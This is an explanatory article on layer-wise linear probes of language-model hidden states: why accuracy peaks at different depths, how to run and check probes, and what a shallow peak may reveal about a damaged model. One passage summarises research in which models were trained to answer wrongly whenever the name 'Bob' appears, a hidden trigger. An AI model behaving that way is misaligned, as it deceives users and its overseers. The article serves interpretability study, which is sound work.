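# Layer-wise linear probes on language model hidden states: why accuracy peaks at different depths, and when a shallow peak means a damaged model

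## What is a layer-wise linear probe, and what does its curve show?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out what information they hold. In a layer-wise study, they train one probe for each layer and plot its accuracy against layer depth. This plot is the probe curve, and the layer with the highest accuracy is the peak layer. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Researchers now also use it on large language models, for instance to find the depth at which a model's activations separate true statements from false ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the approach to neuroscience, where researchers use linear classifiers to decode what the brain represents at a given moment from brain-scan data.

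### From text to hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) probes Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. For each token in the input, the model looks up a vector called the token's embedding, which is a list of numbers (2,048 in Qwen3-1.7B). The embedding doesn't depend on context, so "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about a river and in a loan agreement.

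The embeddings then go through a stack of transformer layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back on. Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, set this out for Llama, Meta's family of open models. In slightly simplified notation, with x⁽ˡ⁾ for the vectors that enter layer l:

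$$r = x^{(l)} + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x^{(l)}))$$

$$x^{(l+1)} = r + \text{FeedForward}(\text{Norm}(r))$$

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. The running sum x is the residual stream, and its value for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. A model with 32 layers therefore yields 33 vectors per token, counting the embedding as layer 0. Only the last vector feeds directly into the model's prediction of the next token. In models like GPT and Llama, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its hidden state can't reflect the words after it. Only the final token's hidden state can summarize the whole input, and many studies put their probes there.

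### The probe

For a label with two values, such as positive (y = 1) and negative (y = 0), the usual probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state h:

$$p(y = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight from the vector w, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts only w and b. The language model's weights stay frozen, so the probe can only use information already in the hidden state.

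The probe divides the space of hidden states with one flat boundary, putting positives on one side and negatives on the other. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) argue in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* that the boundary should be flat because a more flexible classifier could score well by learning a complicated boundary that doesn't correspond to any direction in the residual stream. But a linear probe can miss information that is in the hidden state if no flat boundary separates it. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

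Some studies report accuracy and others report AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Chance performance is an AUROC of 0.5.

### One task from text to curve

Di Palma and colleagues ran the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The probes classified the sentiment of sentences from film reviews in SST-2, a standard dataset, with 6,920 sentences for training and 1,821 for testing.

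The experimenter runs each sentence through the frozen model once and saves the last token's hidden state after every layer. This produces one table per layer, with a row for each sentence, 4,096 columns for the hidden state, and a column of labels that is the same in every table. The experimenter then fits a separate probe to each table, each with its own 4,096 weights and a constant. Each probe classifies held-out test sentences, and its accuracy is one point on the curve.

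At layer 0 a last-token probe has almost nothing to work with. If the sentence ends in a full stop, the embedding of that full stop is identical after praise and after scorn. Attention then starts to bring in the rest of the sentence. In the middle layers the better probes reached about 90%, and the best last-token score was 95.3% at layer 14. Dividing the layer number by the number of layers gives the relative depth, 0.44 here, which allows comparison between models of different sizes. (The winning probe was a linear support vector machine, which also draws a flat boundary but chooses it by a different rule.)

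The same experiment shows why the peak at layer 14 should be treated with caution. Di Palma and colleagues also tried other summaries of the sentence, including one that joins the average, maximum and minimum of the hidden states across all tokens. With this summary, logistic regression scored 96.05% at layer 3 and 95.99% at layer 14. That difference of a single test sentence moves the peak by eleven layers. Whether a peak is worth interpreting depends on how the experimenter runs and checks the probes.

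### What Alain and Bengio found

Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They used the many-class version of the formula above, with a softmax in place of the sigmoid, to predict the category of a photograph from each layer. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with 1,000 categories, the probe's error was 0.99 on the raw input, 0.94 after the first block they measured, and 0.31 after the last. The error rose at only one of the sixteen steps between measuring points, from 0.76 to 0.77. Accuracy rose just as regularly in a second network, Inception v3.

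Probe accuracy can rise from one layer to the next even though a layer, which is computed from the one below, cannot contain more information about the photograph than that layer did (the data processing inequality). Accuracy can rise because a linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can extract the information, not how much there is. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a lion, shown once as a page of hexadecimal code and once as a picture. The code contains more information, but a person could recognize the lion quickly only from the picture.

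They also explain that because the last step of an image classifier is itself a linear classifier, training puts heavy pressure on the final layer to make the categories linearly separable. The separability of the earlier layers is a by-product. Some separability doesn't require training. In a small network for handwritten digits, random weights alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

### Why language models give other curves

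In those experiments, the probe's label was also the label the network had learned to output. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (Konz, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) also tests a concept that is not an output label. The researchers probed an image classifier for "snakes", a concept assembled from 17 of its output categories, and for "high-low frequency", a visual texture where fine detail borders on a smooth area. Accuracy on snakes rose through the last layer, while accuracy on the texture was highest in the intermediate layers and comparatively low at both ends. Konz and colleagues suggest that the snakes curve rises because the network was trained on those categories, and that the texture curve falls because deeper layers combine the texture into higher-level concepts.

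A language model's final layer is used to predict the next token. Most labels that people probe for, such as sentiment or truth, are useful for that prediction but are not its target, so their accuracy curves tend to peak before the last layer. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) trained probes to tell whether a question came with a right or a wrong answer. In six models from four families, accuracy started at chance, peaked between 0.21 and 0.52 of relative depth, and had dropped by 0.07 to 0.12 at the last layer. *Layer by Layer: Uncovering Hidden Representations in Language Models* (Skean, 2025) advises practitioners to test the layers between 20% and 70% of depth for their own tasks.

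The hump is common, but it is one of several shapes, and a single model can produce more than one. Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B and probed the last token of the question, before the model had produced any answer. The curve depended on the label:

- Whether the question concerned events after the end of the model's training data was readable within a few layers and remained so: an early plateau. Nearly every such question names a year, so there was little to compute.
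- Whether the coming answer would be correct peaked mid-network, as a hump. This one needs caution, because the probe beat a classifier that had only the question's text and category by about three percentage points at most, which is within the noise.
- Whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer rose steadily and peaked at the deepest layer. That fits the snakes pattern, since the opening of a refusal is something the final layer has to output.

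Humps also vary in sharpness. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, probed Llama-3.2-3B for ten emotions and found the best accuracy, 63.6%, at layer 11 of 28. A word-counting baseline reached 54.6%. Layers 8 to 17 all did about as well as layer 11, so the peak is better described as a broad middle region than as a single layer. Where a curve climbs and then stays level, the peak layer is even less informative. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) probed a 70-billion-parameter model for whether a prompt would derail its response. Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, then stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76.

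The remaining common shape is an early peak followed by a decline. Di Palma and colleagues found it in an undamaged Llama 3.1 8B when they probed for six emotions instead of positive or negative sentiment. Accuracy peaked at layer 4 (68.9%) when the probe used the last token, and at layer 0 when it used other summaries of the sentence.

Some curves fit none of these descriptions. A LessWrong post, *I have been poking around with LLMs, and I found some results*, describes two peaks in Llama-3.3-70B, at layers 12 to 16 and again at 25 to 33, in how strongly the model represents relations between pairs of items. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a study of *Steering Without Breaking* (2026)

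[Correction: the unfinished sentence just above, beginning "In *Steering Without Breaking*", is a drafting slip and should be deleted. The paragraph continues as follows.]

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports a dip in the curve for one diffusion language model, a type of model that generates text by filling in blanks instead of writing from left to right. Sentiment accuracy fell from 81.5% at layer 0 to 77.8% at layer 4, then rose to 83.2% at the last layer.

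### The inverted peak

An inverted peak is a probe curve that peaks in the shallow layers on a task where a reference model peaks in the middle or late layers. The reference model is an intact model of the same architecture, usually the one the suspect model was made from. "Inverted peak" is a description, not an established term, and is easy to confuse with "inverted-U". *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) uses "inverted-U" for the ordinary hump-shaped curve, such as a Qwen-7B curve that reaches 0.963 at layers 17 to 19 and falls to 0.845 at the end.

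The definition needs the reference model because an intact model can also have a shallow peak. Three studies have probed Llama 3.2 3B for emotion. Di Palma and colleagues found the peak at layer 4 with last-token probes, Bollepally and colleagues found it at layer 11, and *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reported it at layer 14. The studies differed in their datasets, sets of emotions and probing details, so a comparison between a suspect model and its reference has to hold all of these fixed. Not every intact model is a suitable reference, because peak depth also varies between models. In Marín's experiment, which used one dataset and one procedure throughout, StableLM-2 1.6B peaked at 0.21 of relative depth and Gemma 2 2B at 0.52.

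Even in a fair comparison, a peak that has moved to the shallow layers can have a harmless explanation. The model may compute the feature early, or the feature may need little computation because it is evident from the wording of the input. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) found some early peaks of the second kind. Probes trained on those early layers did poorly on later ones, and the paper suggests they may have relied on surface cues such as sentence length.

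Alternatively, a shallow peak could mean that the model is damaged and its later layers no longer build the feature, or no longer keep it in a linearly readable form. The peak layer is only where the curve is highest, so it can move to layer 3 either because accuracy rose at layer 3 or because accuracy fell at all later layers while layer 3 stayed the same.

Alain and Bengio had already used probes to find a related fault. They built a deliberately bad 128-layer network for recognising handwritten digits and added a connection that bypassed the first half. Probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half, even though the network now trained. That fault was in the shallow layers, whereas an inverted peak, if it indicates damage, would point to a fault in the deep layers.

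## How should the probes be run so that the peak can be trusted?

A probing experiment involves a series of choices, and most of them can move the peak while the model stays the same.

### Choosing a token and saving the hidden states

The experimenter first chooses which hidden state will represent the input. Most studies use the last token's hidden state or the average over all tokens. The better option depends partly on how much labelled data there is. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compared the options on seven sizes of Qwen2.5. With 100 labelled examples, the last token worked best. With 10,000, a learned weighted average of the last few positions lowered the probe's error by 0.025 to 0.046.

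Whether to probe a word's last token or the average of its tokens depends partly on where the information sits. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) probed 16 open models for spelling facts, such as a word's last letter, and compared each probe with a baseline that used only simple properties of the word, such as its length. For the last letter, a probe on the last token beat the baseline by 31 percentage points, while a probe on the average beat it by 18. Averaging worked better for the first letter.

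The choice of token also changes the shape of the curve. On the word's own tokens, about 70% of the signal above the baseline was already in the embeddings. On the last token of a question about the word, accuracy rose briefly at about 10% of depth and rose again past the halfway point, much more so in larger models. Probing the same model for the same property could therefore suggest quite different depths, depending on the token.

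It is easy to read hidden states from the wrong token position, and doing so produces no error message. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) report this mistake in their own data in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, where they used hidden states to predict whether a long chain of reasoning would end in a correct answer. Their software padded shorter texts on the left so that all texts in a batch had the same length, but the saved token positions didn't account for the padding. The probes therefore read tokens up to 512 positions too early, and only about half of the readings for the final step fell inside that step. Printing the token at the saved position for a few examples would catch this kind of error.

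Layer numbering can also shift the reported peak. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, so Kazei saved 29 hidden states per question, with the embedding at index 0. Numbering the same list from 1 would put every reported peak one layer too deep. Kazei's entry 28 also differs from the earlier entries because it is saved after the normalization that a model applies to its final hidden state before predicting the next token. The refusal probe separated the classes equally well when Kazei refitted it on the version before normalization. A paper should still state which version it used, because normalization could cause a jump or drop at the last point of a curve.

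Ordinary rounding differences have little effect on accuracy when the probe reads the prompt. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three models and tested them on hidden states produced with other batch sizes and number formats. On the last prompt token, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points. On tokens the model had generated, it changed by up to 2.35 points, because rounding differences sometimes led the model to write different text. When comparing two models, it is safer to probe a fixed prompt than each model's own output.

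Khatri also ran into a failure that could produce a false inverted peak. The 16-bit format fp16 can't store numbers above 65,504, and the activations of Gemma-3-4B exceed that. Khatri saved hidden states at layers 3, 17, 26 and 34, but in fp16 only those from layer 3 were valid numbers, so Khatri discarded these runs. If a script had silently replaced the invalid values with zeros, the plot would have shown above-chance accuracy at layer 3 and chance accuracy at the three deeper layers, even though the model's weights were undamaged.

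### Fitting the probe

Next, the experimenter standardizes each coordinate of the hidden states by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise, the penalty described below would fall more heavily on coordinates with small values, which need larger weights to have the same effect. The experimenter should compute the means and standard deviations from the training examples only, so that the test examples don't influence the probe.

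The penalty is there because hidden states are long and datasets are often short. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used 444 programming tasks and hidden states of 2,560 numbers. Each probe trained on about 355 tasks. When there are more coordinates than examples, a flat boundary can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Regularization limits this by charging the probe for large weights. The usual version, the L2 penalty, adds the squared length of w to the prediction error:

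$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(y_i \mid h_i) \;+\; \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

A larger λ forces smaller weights. Di Cicco tried five values of λ and chose between them by cross-validation. He split the training data into five parts, trained on four, scored on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used once for scoring. He also compressed the hidden states with principal component analysis, again fitted only on training data.

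The best probe settings can differ between layers. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compressed hidden states to a few dimensions before predicting whether an answer was correct. Three or four dimensions worked best in the early layers and four to eight in the late layers, while probes with more than 16 overfitted. Using one setting throughout could therefore favour some layers, so each layer should be tuned separately by the same rule. The number of dimensions had a modest effect compared with depth. With five dimensions, AUROC ranged from 0.52 at layer 0 to 0.92 at layer 23. At layer 23, going from one dimension to five raised it only from 0.86 to 0.92.

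A more flexible classifier rarely outperforms a linear probe by enough to justify the extra risk of overfitting. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* found that, with a million labels, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network changed AUROC by −0.001 ± 0.011 across 13 models.

### Splitting the data and choosing the layer

The experimenter needs three sets of examples: a training set to fit the probe's weights, a validation set to choose the penalty and the layer, and a test set to measure the score to report. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, trains a probe at each sampled layer, selects one layer on validation data, and evaluates that layer once on the test set.

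Many papers skip the validation set and report the highest point of the test curve. This inflates the result, because the highest test score is partly due to chance. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured the inflation in models of brain-wave recordings. Choosing the layer on validation data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 comparisons. In nine of those comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the output layer when chosen on test data but did worse when chosen on validation data. The inflation was smaller in the language models that Acharya and colleagues studied, at 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points per task.

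With only a few hundred examples, a separate validation set may cost too much data. Di Cicco used nested cross-validation instead. He set aside a random 20% of the tasks for testing, chose the layer and the penalty by cross-validation within the other 80%, scored the chosen probe on the test tasks, and repeated all of this with 50 different splits. The average AUROC was 0.881. The choice of layer was much less stable:

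| Layer | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times chosen (of 50) | 13 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cross-validated AUROC, thousandths below the best layer | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

(The AUROC figures come from a separate run over the same layers, in which layer 30 scored 0.878.) Each of the eight layers ranked first at least twice, and their scores lie within 0.005 of each other. The data therefore support the claim that these layers predict correctness, but hardly justify singling out layer 30. Di Cicco also saved only the last eight of the model's 36 layers, so a layer before 29 could score higher.

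A random split isn't enough when examples are related. If chains of reasoning for the same maths problem are on both sides of the split, the probe can score well by recognizing the problem. In the data of Subhnil and colleagues, 97.6% of the validation examples would have shared a problem with a training example under a random split. Splitting by problem instead barely changed the overall AUROC, but for the smaller model it shrank one of their main results, a difference between two kinds of failure, from 0.085 to 0.037. Acharya and colleagues took the same precaution with words, so that none appeared in both training and test labels.

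### Ruling out other explanations for the score

A probe can also score well for reasons that have little to do with what the model computes, and different controls catch different reasons.

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. Shuffling leaves only accidental links between hidden states and labels, so held-out accuracy should be near chance. If it's consistently higher, something in the procedure leaks information. The shuffle should be repeated many times, because the accuracy from a single shuffle can be far from chance by luck. In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) probed Gemma 3 1B for sentiment with 48 test sentences and reports that real accuracy exceeded shuffled accuracy by as much as 0.73. Since accuracy can't exceed 1, the shuffled probe must have scored 0.27 or less, far below the 0.5 expected by chance.

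Repeating the whole procedure on shuffled labels, including the choice of the best layer, can also show how much the search over layers inflates the peak. Kazei did this for the gap between the best of 29 layers and the best text-only classifier, and concluded that gaps of about one percentage point shouldn't count as evidence.

A control task is a stricter test for probes on single words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked with part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might always have the tag for an adverb. The probe can learn this only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined selectivity as:

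$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's high accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about the hidden states, because it could do nearly as well on tags with no linguistic content. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably raise selectivity. Shrinking the network's hidden layer to 10 units raised it to between 15 and 17, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

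The peak can also move when layers are compared by selectivity instead of accuracy. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent layers. Its first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that the first layer may be more accurate because word identity is easier to read there. A shallow layer can therefore have higher accuracy because it makes memorization easier for the probe.

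*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble real language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but always gets the same tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. Its own method scored 74.48% on the control task and looked like the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the hidden states, which penalizes a complicated probe without separate tuning. Despite these criticisms, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on a probe's capacity.

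Random labels work as a control only if they are attached to something that occurs in both the training and test sets. Test sentences don't occur in the training set, so a probe couldn't have memorized a random label for each one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) instead attaches random labels to positions in a chain of reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from the chain into another run of the model will produce the right answer, which happens more often with states from early in the chain. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by reading the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled control by 0.284 AUROC on average for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they use more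 information than position.

An untrained network with the same layers as the real model but random weights controls for the architecture. Its hidden states still differ from word to word, and its attention layers still mix tokens, so a probe may well beat chance on it. Training isn't needed to explain any accuracy the two networks share. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* shows why the untrained network's whole curve should be plotted. In one comparison, an intermediate layer beat the output by 0.202 even with proper validation, but the untrained network's curve had the same shape. The peak came from the design of the network's input stage.

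A bag-of-words classifier uses only which words occur in the text, not their order or the model's hidden states, so its score shows how well the wording alone predicts the label. Other surface features are worth testing in the same way. In Di Cicco's data, prompt length predicted whether the model's code would work with an AUROC of 0.657. Removing the linear effect of length from every coordinate of the hidden states lowered the probe's score only from 0.881 to 0.842, so most of its signal didn't come from length. Subhnil and colleagues' probe reached 0.81, while a classifier using eleven text features reached 0.77 to 0.78, a gap smaller than the 0.05 they had required in advance. Such a baseline is a horizontal line on a plot of probe score by layer, and a probe curve close to that line gives little reason to think that the layers have computed anything.

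### The layer-0 baseline

The probe's score on the embeddings is the most relevant control for shallow peaks. Leung's sentiment probe classified every test sentence correctly at layer 0, before any transformer layer had run, even though he had made sure that no sentiment word appeared in both the training and the test sentences. "Glorious" and "wonderful" are different tokens with similar embeddings, so a probe that has learned one can classify the other.

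He then changed the task so that no single word gave away the answer. The new label depended on both an adjective and whether it was negated, so "wonderful" and "not terrible" counted as positive, while "terrible" and "not wonderful" counted as negative. A bag-of-words classifier scored at chance, as did the probe at layer 0 (0.500). The probe's accuracy at layers 1 to 7 was 0.59, 0.64, 0.56, 0.73, 0.88, 0.97 and 0.98, and it reached 1.000 at layer 8. Accuracy ended at 1.000 on both tasks in the same model, but only the negation task required the model's layers to combine words.

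The layer-0 baseline is informative only if the probed embeddings include those of the relevant words. Leung averaged over all tokens, whereas a last-token probe has almost no information to use at layer 0. An experimenter who probes the last token should therefore add a separate baseline that averages the embeddings of the whole input.

### How much of a peak is noise?

Suppose a probe classifies 85% of 400 test examples correctly. The standard error of that accuracy is:

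$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{400}} \approx 0.018$$

A probe accuracy of 85% with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 81.5% to 88.5%. The highest point of a curve is even less reliable, because choosing the best layer favours scores that are high by chance. If a model had 33 layers with a true accuracy of 85% and independent errors, the best of them would be expected to score close to 89%. In practice the bias is smaller, but still present, because neighbouring hidden states are similar and every probe is tested on the same examples, so the errors aren't independent.

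Using the same test examples for every layer also allows a more precise comparison between two layers. Both probes are right or both are wrong on most examples, so only the examples where one is right and the other wrong help show which layer is better. In a constructed case with 400 examples, the layer 12 probe gets 340 right (85.0%) and the layer 20 probe gets 346 right (86.5%). If layer 20 alone is right on 18 examples and layer 12 alone on 12, the gap of 1.5 points has a standard error of about 1.4 points and could easily be chance. If those counts are 7 and 1, the same gap has a standard error of only 0.7 points, which is much stronger evidence for layer 20.

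The paired bootstrap does this comparison without a formula and works for AUROC too:

1. Draw 400 examples at random from the 400 test examples, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Score both layers on this same draw and record the difference.
3. Repeat a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval for the gap.

Recording the best layer in each draw also shows how much the peak moves. If several examples come from the same problem or document, the experimenter should draw whole problems or documents. The bootstrap keeps the trained probes fixed, so it leaves out the variation that comes from training them. Repeating the training with new splits, as Di Cicco did, includes that variation.

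Subhnil and colleagues applied a bootstrap to every layer of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, using a small transformer as the probe instead of a linear classifier. Both curves peaked at layer 23 of 36. For the 4B model, the AUROC there was 0.726, with an interval from 0.708 to 0.745 that overlapped those of most neighbouring layers, and they call this a broad plateau. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two layers are equal, and a paired comparison might find differences between some of them. But the peak also depended on the measure. When they used V-information, which measures how much a given type of probe reduces uncertainty about the label, the peak moved to layer 28 in the 4B model and layer 18 in the 8B model. This weakens the evidence that layer 23 is special.

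### Ties and curves at chance

When accuracy reaches its ceiling at many layers, the reported peak depends on how the software breaks ties, and it commonly picks the first tied layer. Leung's sentiment curve stays at 1.000 for most of the network, so his output reads "Best layer: 0". Both a damaged model and an intact one could give that result on this task. A harder task would help separate them, as would a measure that still varies when accuracy doesn't, such as the probe's average log-loss.

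A curve that stays at chance still has a highest point. In a balanced task with 400 test examples, the best of 33 uninformative layers could reach 55% by luck. One example is in Miyashita (2026), *Controlling Logical Collapse in LLMs via Algebraic Ontology Projection over F2*. Miyashita trained a small two-layer projection on 42 pairs of concepts, then tested on 15 new pairs whether it could tell if one concept was a kind of the other, as an eagle is a kind of bird. For an instruction-tuned Gemma-2 without a special system prompt, the paper lists a peak of 53.33% (8 of 15 pairs) at layer 0. Nine of the pairs were positive, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 60%. The final layer also scored 53.33%. Miyashita chose the peak layer by a separate measure of logical consistency, so another layer may have had higher accuracy. This peak therefore doesn't show where Gemma-2 represents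 such relations.

An experimenter should check that the curve beats chance and the text-only baselines before naming a peak layer. If a suspect model fails this check, it has either lost the feature in linearly readable form or never had it, and the position of the curve's highest point is meaningless.

### Steadier summaries than the peak

The earliest informative layer is less sensitive to small differences near the top of the curve. The rule comes from Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. It selects the shallowest layer l that satisfies:

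$$\text{AUROC}(l) - 0.5 \;\geq\; 0.95 \times (\text{AUROC}_{\max} - 0.5)$$

If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, the rule accepts the first layer that reaches 0.88. Mallen and colleagues apply the rule to validation data. They had trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and wanted probes that would still find the right answer. Probes from the middle layers carried over to the "Bob" prompts more reliably than probes from later layers, so the researchers preferred the earliest layer with a good score. When the rule is used to describe a curve of probe scores across layers, it marks where the rise is nearly complete, usually at a shallower layer than the peak.

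The rule needs the same check against chance as the peak does. If the best AUROC is 0.52, any layer above 0.519 qualifies. Mallen and colleagues fall back on the middle layer when no layer qualifies, but under their formula that happens only if every layer scores below 0.5.

Another option is the shallowest layer within a fixed distance of the maximum, such as 0.5 percentage points. On Leung's negation task this gives layer 8, while the 95% rule, applied to accuracy instead of AUROC, gives layer 7. Accuracy at the two layers differs by one test sentence out of 64. A tolerance of 0.5 points makes sense with several thousand test examples, but with 400 it is only two examples, so about one standard error is more realistic. Kazei reports the full range of layers within one standard deviation of the peak. For one of his labels, whether the model would correctly answer a question about an obscure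 fact, this range covers nearly the whole network, so the curve has no meaningful peak.

The experimenter should report the relative depth of any layer along with its number. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, the best layer for truth was between 64% and 80% of depth in all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a pattern that would be hard to see from layer numbers alone. The precision of the relative depth depends on how many layers the experimenter probed. Acharya and colleagues probed 12 evenly spaced layers in each model, so they can't locate a peak more finely than about 8% of depth.

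Layer numbers can mislead. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, Raja and Vats (2025) trained probes to tell whether a prompt contained a sentiment, arithmetic or question-answering task. Accuracy in distilgpt2 was highest around layers 5 to 6, which they call the "middle layers" and describe as an earlier peak than in larger models. But distilgpt2 has only six layers, so layers 5 and 6 are at relative depths of 0.83 and 1.0. Even if their numbering counts the embedding as layer 1, the peak is at 0.67 to 0.83. In a 32-layer model, layer 5 would be at 0.16.

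## Why can accuracy rise and then fall with depth?

Both the rise and the fall in probe accuracy are puzzling. Accuracy often rises through the first third or half of the network, even though no layer can add information about the text. The fall is surprising because layers only add to the residual stream, so one might expect a feature to stay readable once a layer has written it there.

### The data processing inequality

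Let Y be the label, such as a review's sentiment, and let H⁽ˡ⁾ be the hidden states of all tokens after layer l. The mutual information I(Y; H) is the number of bits by which seeing H reduces the uncertainty about Y. The data processing inequality states that it can't grow from one layer to the next:

$$I(Y; H^{(l+1)}) \;\leq\; I(Y; H^{(l)})$$

The model computes the hidden states of layer l+1 from those of layer l, so deeper hidden states can't contain any information about the label that shallower ones lack.

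Mutual information might not fall either. Suppose 1,000 different sentences produce 1,000 different sets of hidden states at every layer. A large enough lookup table could then map the hidden states at any layer to the sentence's label. Mutual information would stay at its maximum at every depth, so it can't explain why probe accuracy rises or why it falls.

It is also hard to measure. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) mentions an analysis of VGG16, an image classifier, in which the estimates satisfied the inequality at every layer except one. The inequality is a theorem, so the exception must be an estimation error.

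### Usable information

A linear probe has no lookup table, so its score depends on the form of the information as well as the amount. V-information, which Subhnil and colleagues used, takes this into account. It is also called usable information, and Xu and colleagues proposed it in 2020. V is the set of classifiers that the experimenter allows, and L is the lowest average log-loss that any of them can reach:

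$$I_V(H \to Y) = L_V(Y) - L_V(Y \mid H)$$

The classifier has the hidden states as input only in the second term; in the first it has no input and can only guess from how common each label is. For a label with two equally common values, the first term is 1 bit. If the best logistic regression on the hidden states has an average loss of 0.3 bits, they hold 0.7 bits that a logistic regression can use.

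Usable information equals mutual information when V contains every possible classifier, so it can't increase with depth in that case. It can increase if V contains only logistic regressions, because a layer can perform computations that a logistic regression can't.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) show in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that hidden states can contain information that a linear probe mostly fails to recover. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where a ÷ b is the number c for which b × c and a leave the same remainder when divided by 97. There are 97 possible answers, so guessing is right about 1% of the time. The model had a small neural network in place of the usual linear output step, and it reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems. A linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers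 in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too.

### A constructed example

A toy model with three coordinates and made-up numbers can reproduce both the rise and the fall in accuracy. Let x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the label be their product, y = x₁x₂, which is +1 when the two inputs agree and −1 when they differ.

At the start the hidden state is (x₁, x₂, 0). A logistic regression computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. The two cases with y = +1 are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and their totals add up to 2b. The two cases with y = −1 also add up to 2b. To classify all four correctly, b would have to be both positive and negative. Training settles on weights of zero, which gives every case a probability of 0.5. (A flat boundary could get three of the four cases right by cutting off one corner, but its log-loss would be worse.)

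Next, a feed-forward part writes the product into the third coordinate. This takes only two units of the common ReLU type, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero:

$$x_1 x_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2) - 1$$

The probe can now put all its weight on the third coordinate and is always right.

To see how accuracy can fall, suppose the third coordinate also contains unrelated variation, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. The product still stands out clearly at its full size of ±1. Later layers can then shrink it by adding a value of the opposite sign to the residual stream.

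| Stage | Size of the product in the third coordinate | Mutual information with y | Accuracy of logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 bit | 50% |
| Product written | ±1 | 1 bit | practically 100% |
| Product shrunk | ±0.4 | 1 bit | 98% |
| Shrunk further | ±0.2 | 1 bit | 84% |
| Shrunk further | ±0.1 | 1 bit | 69% |

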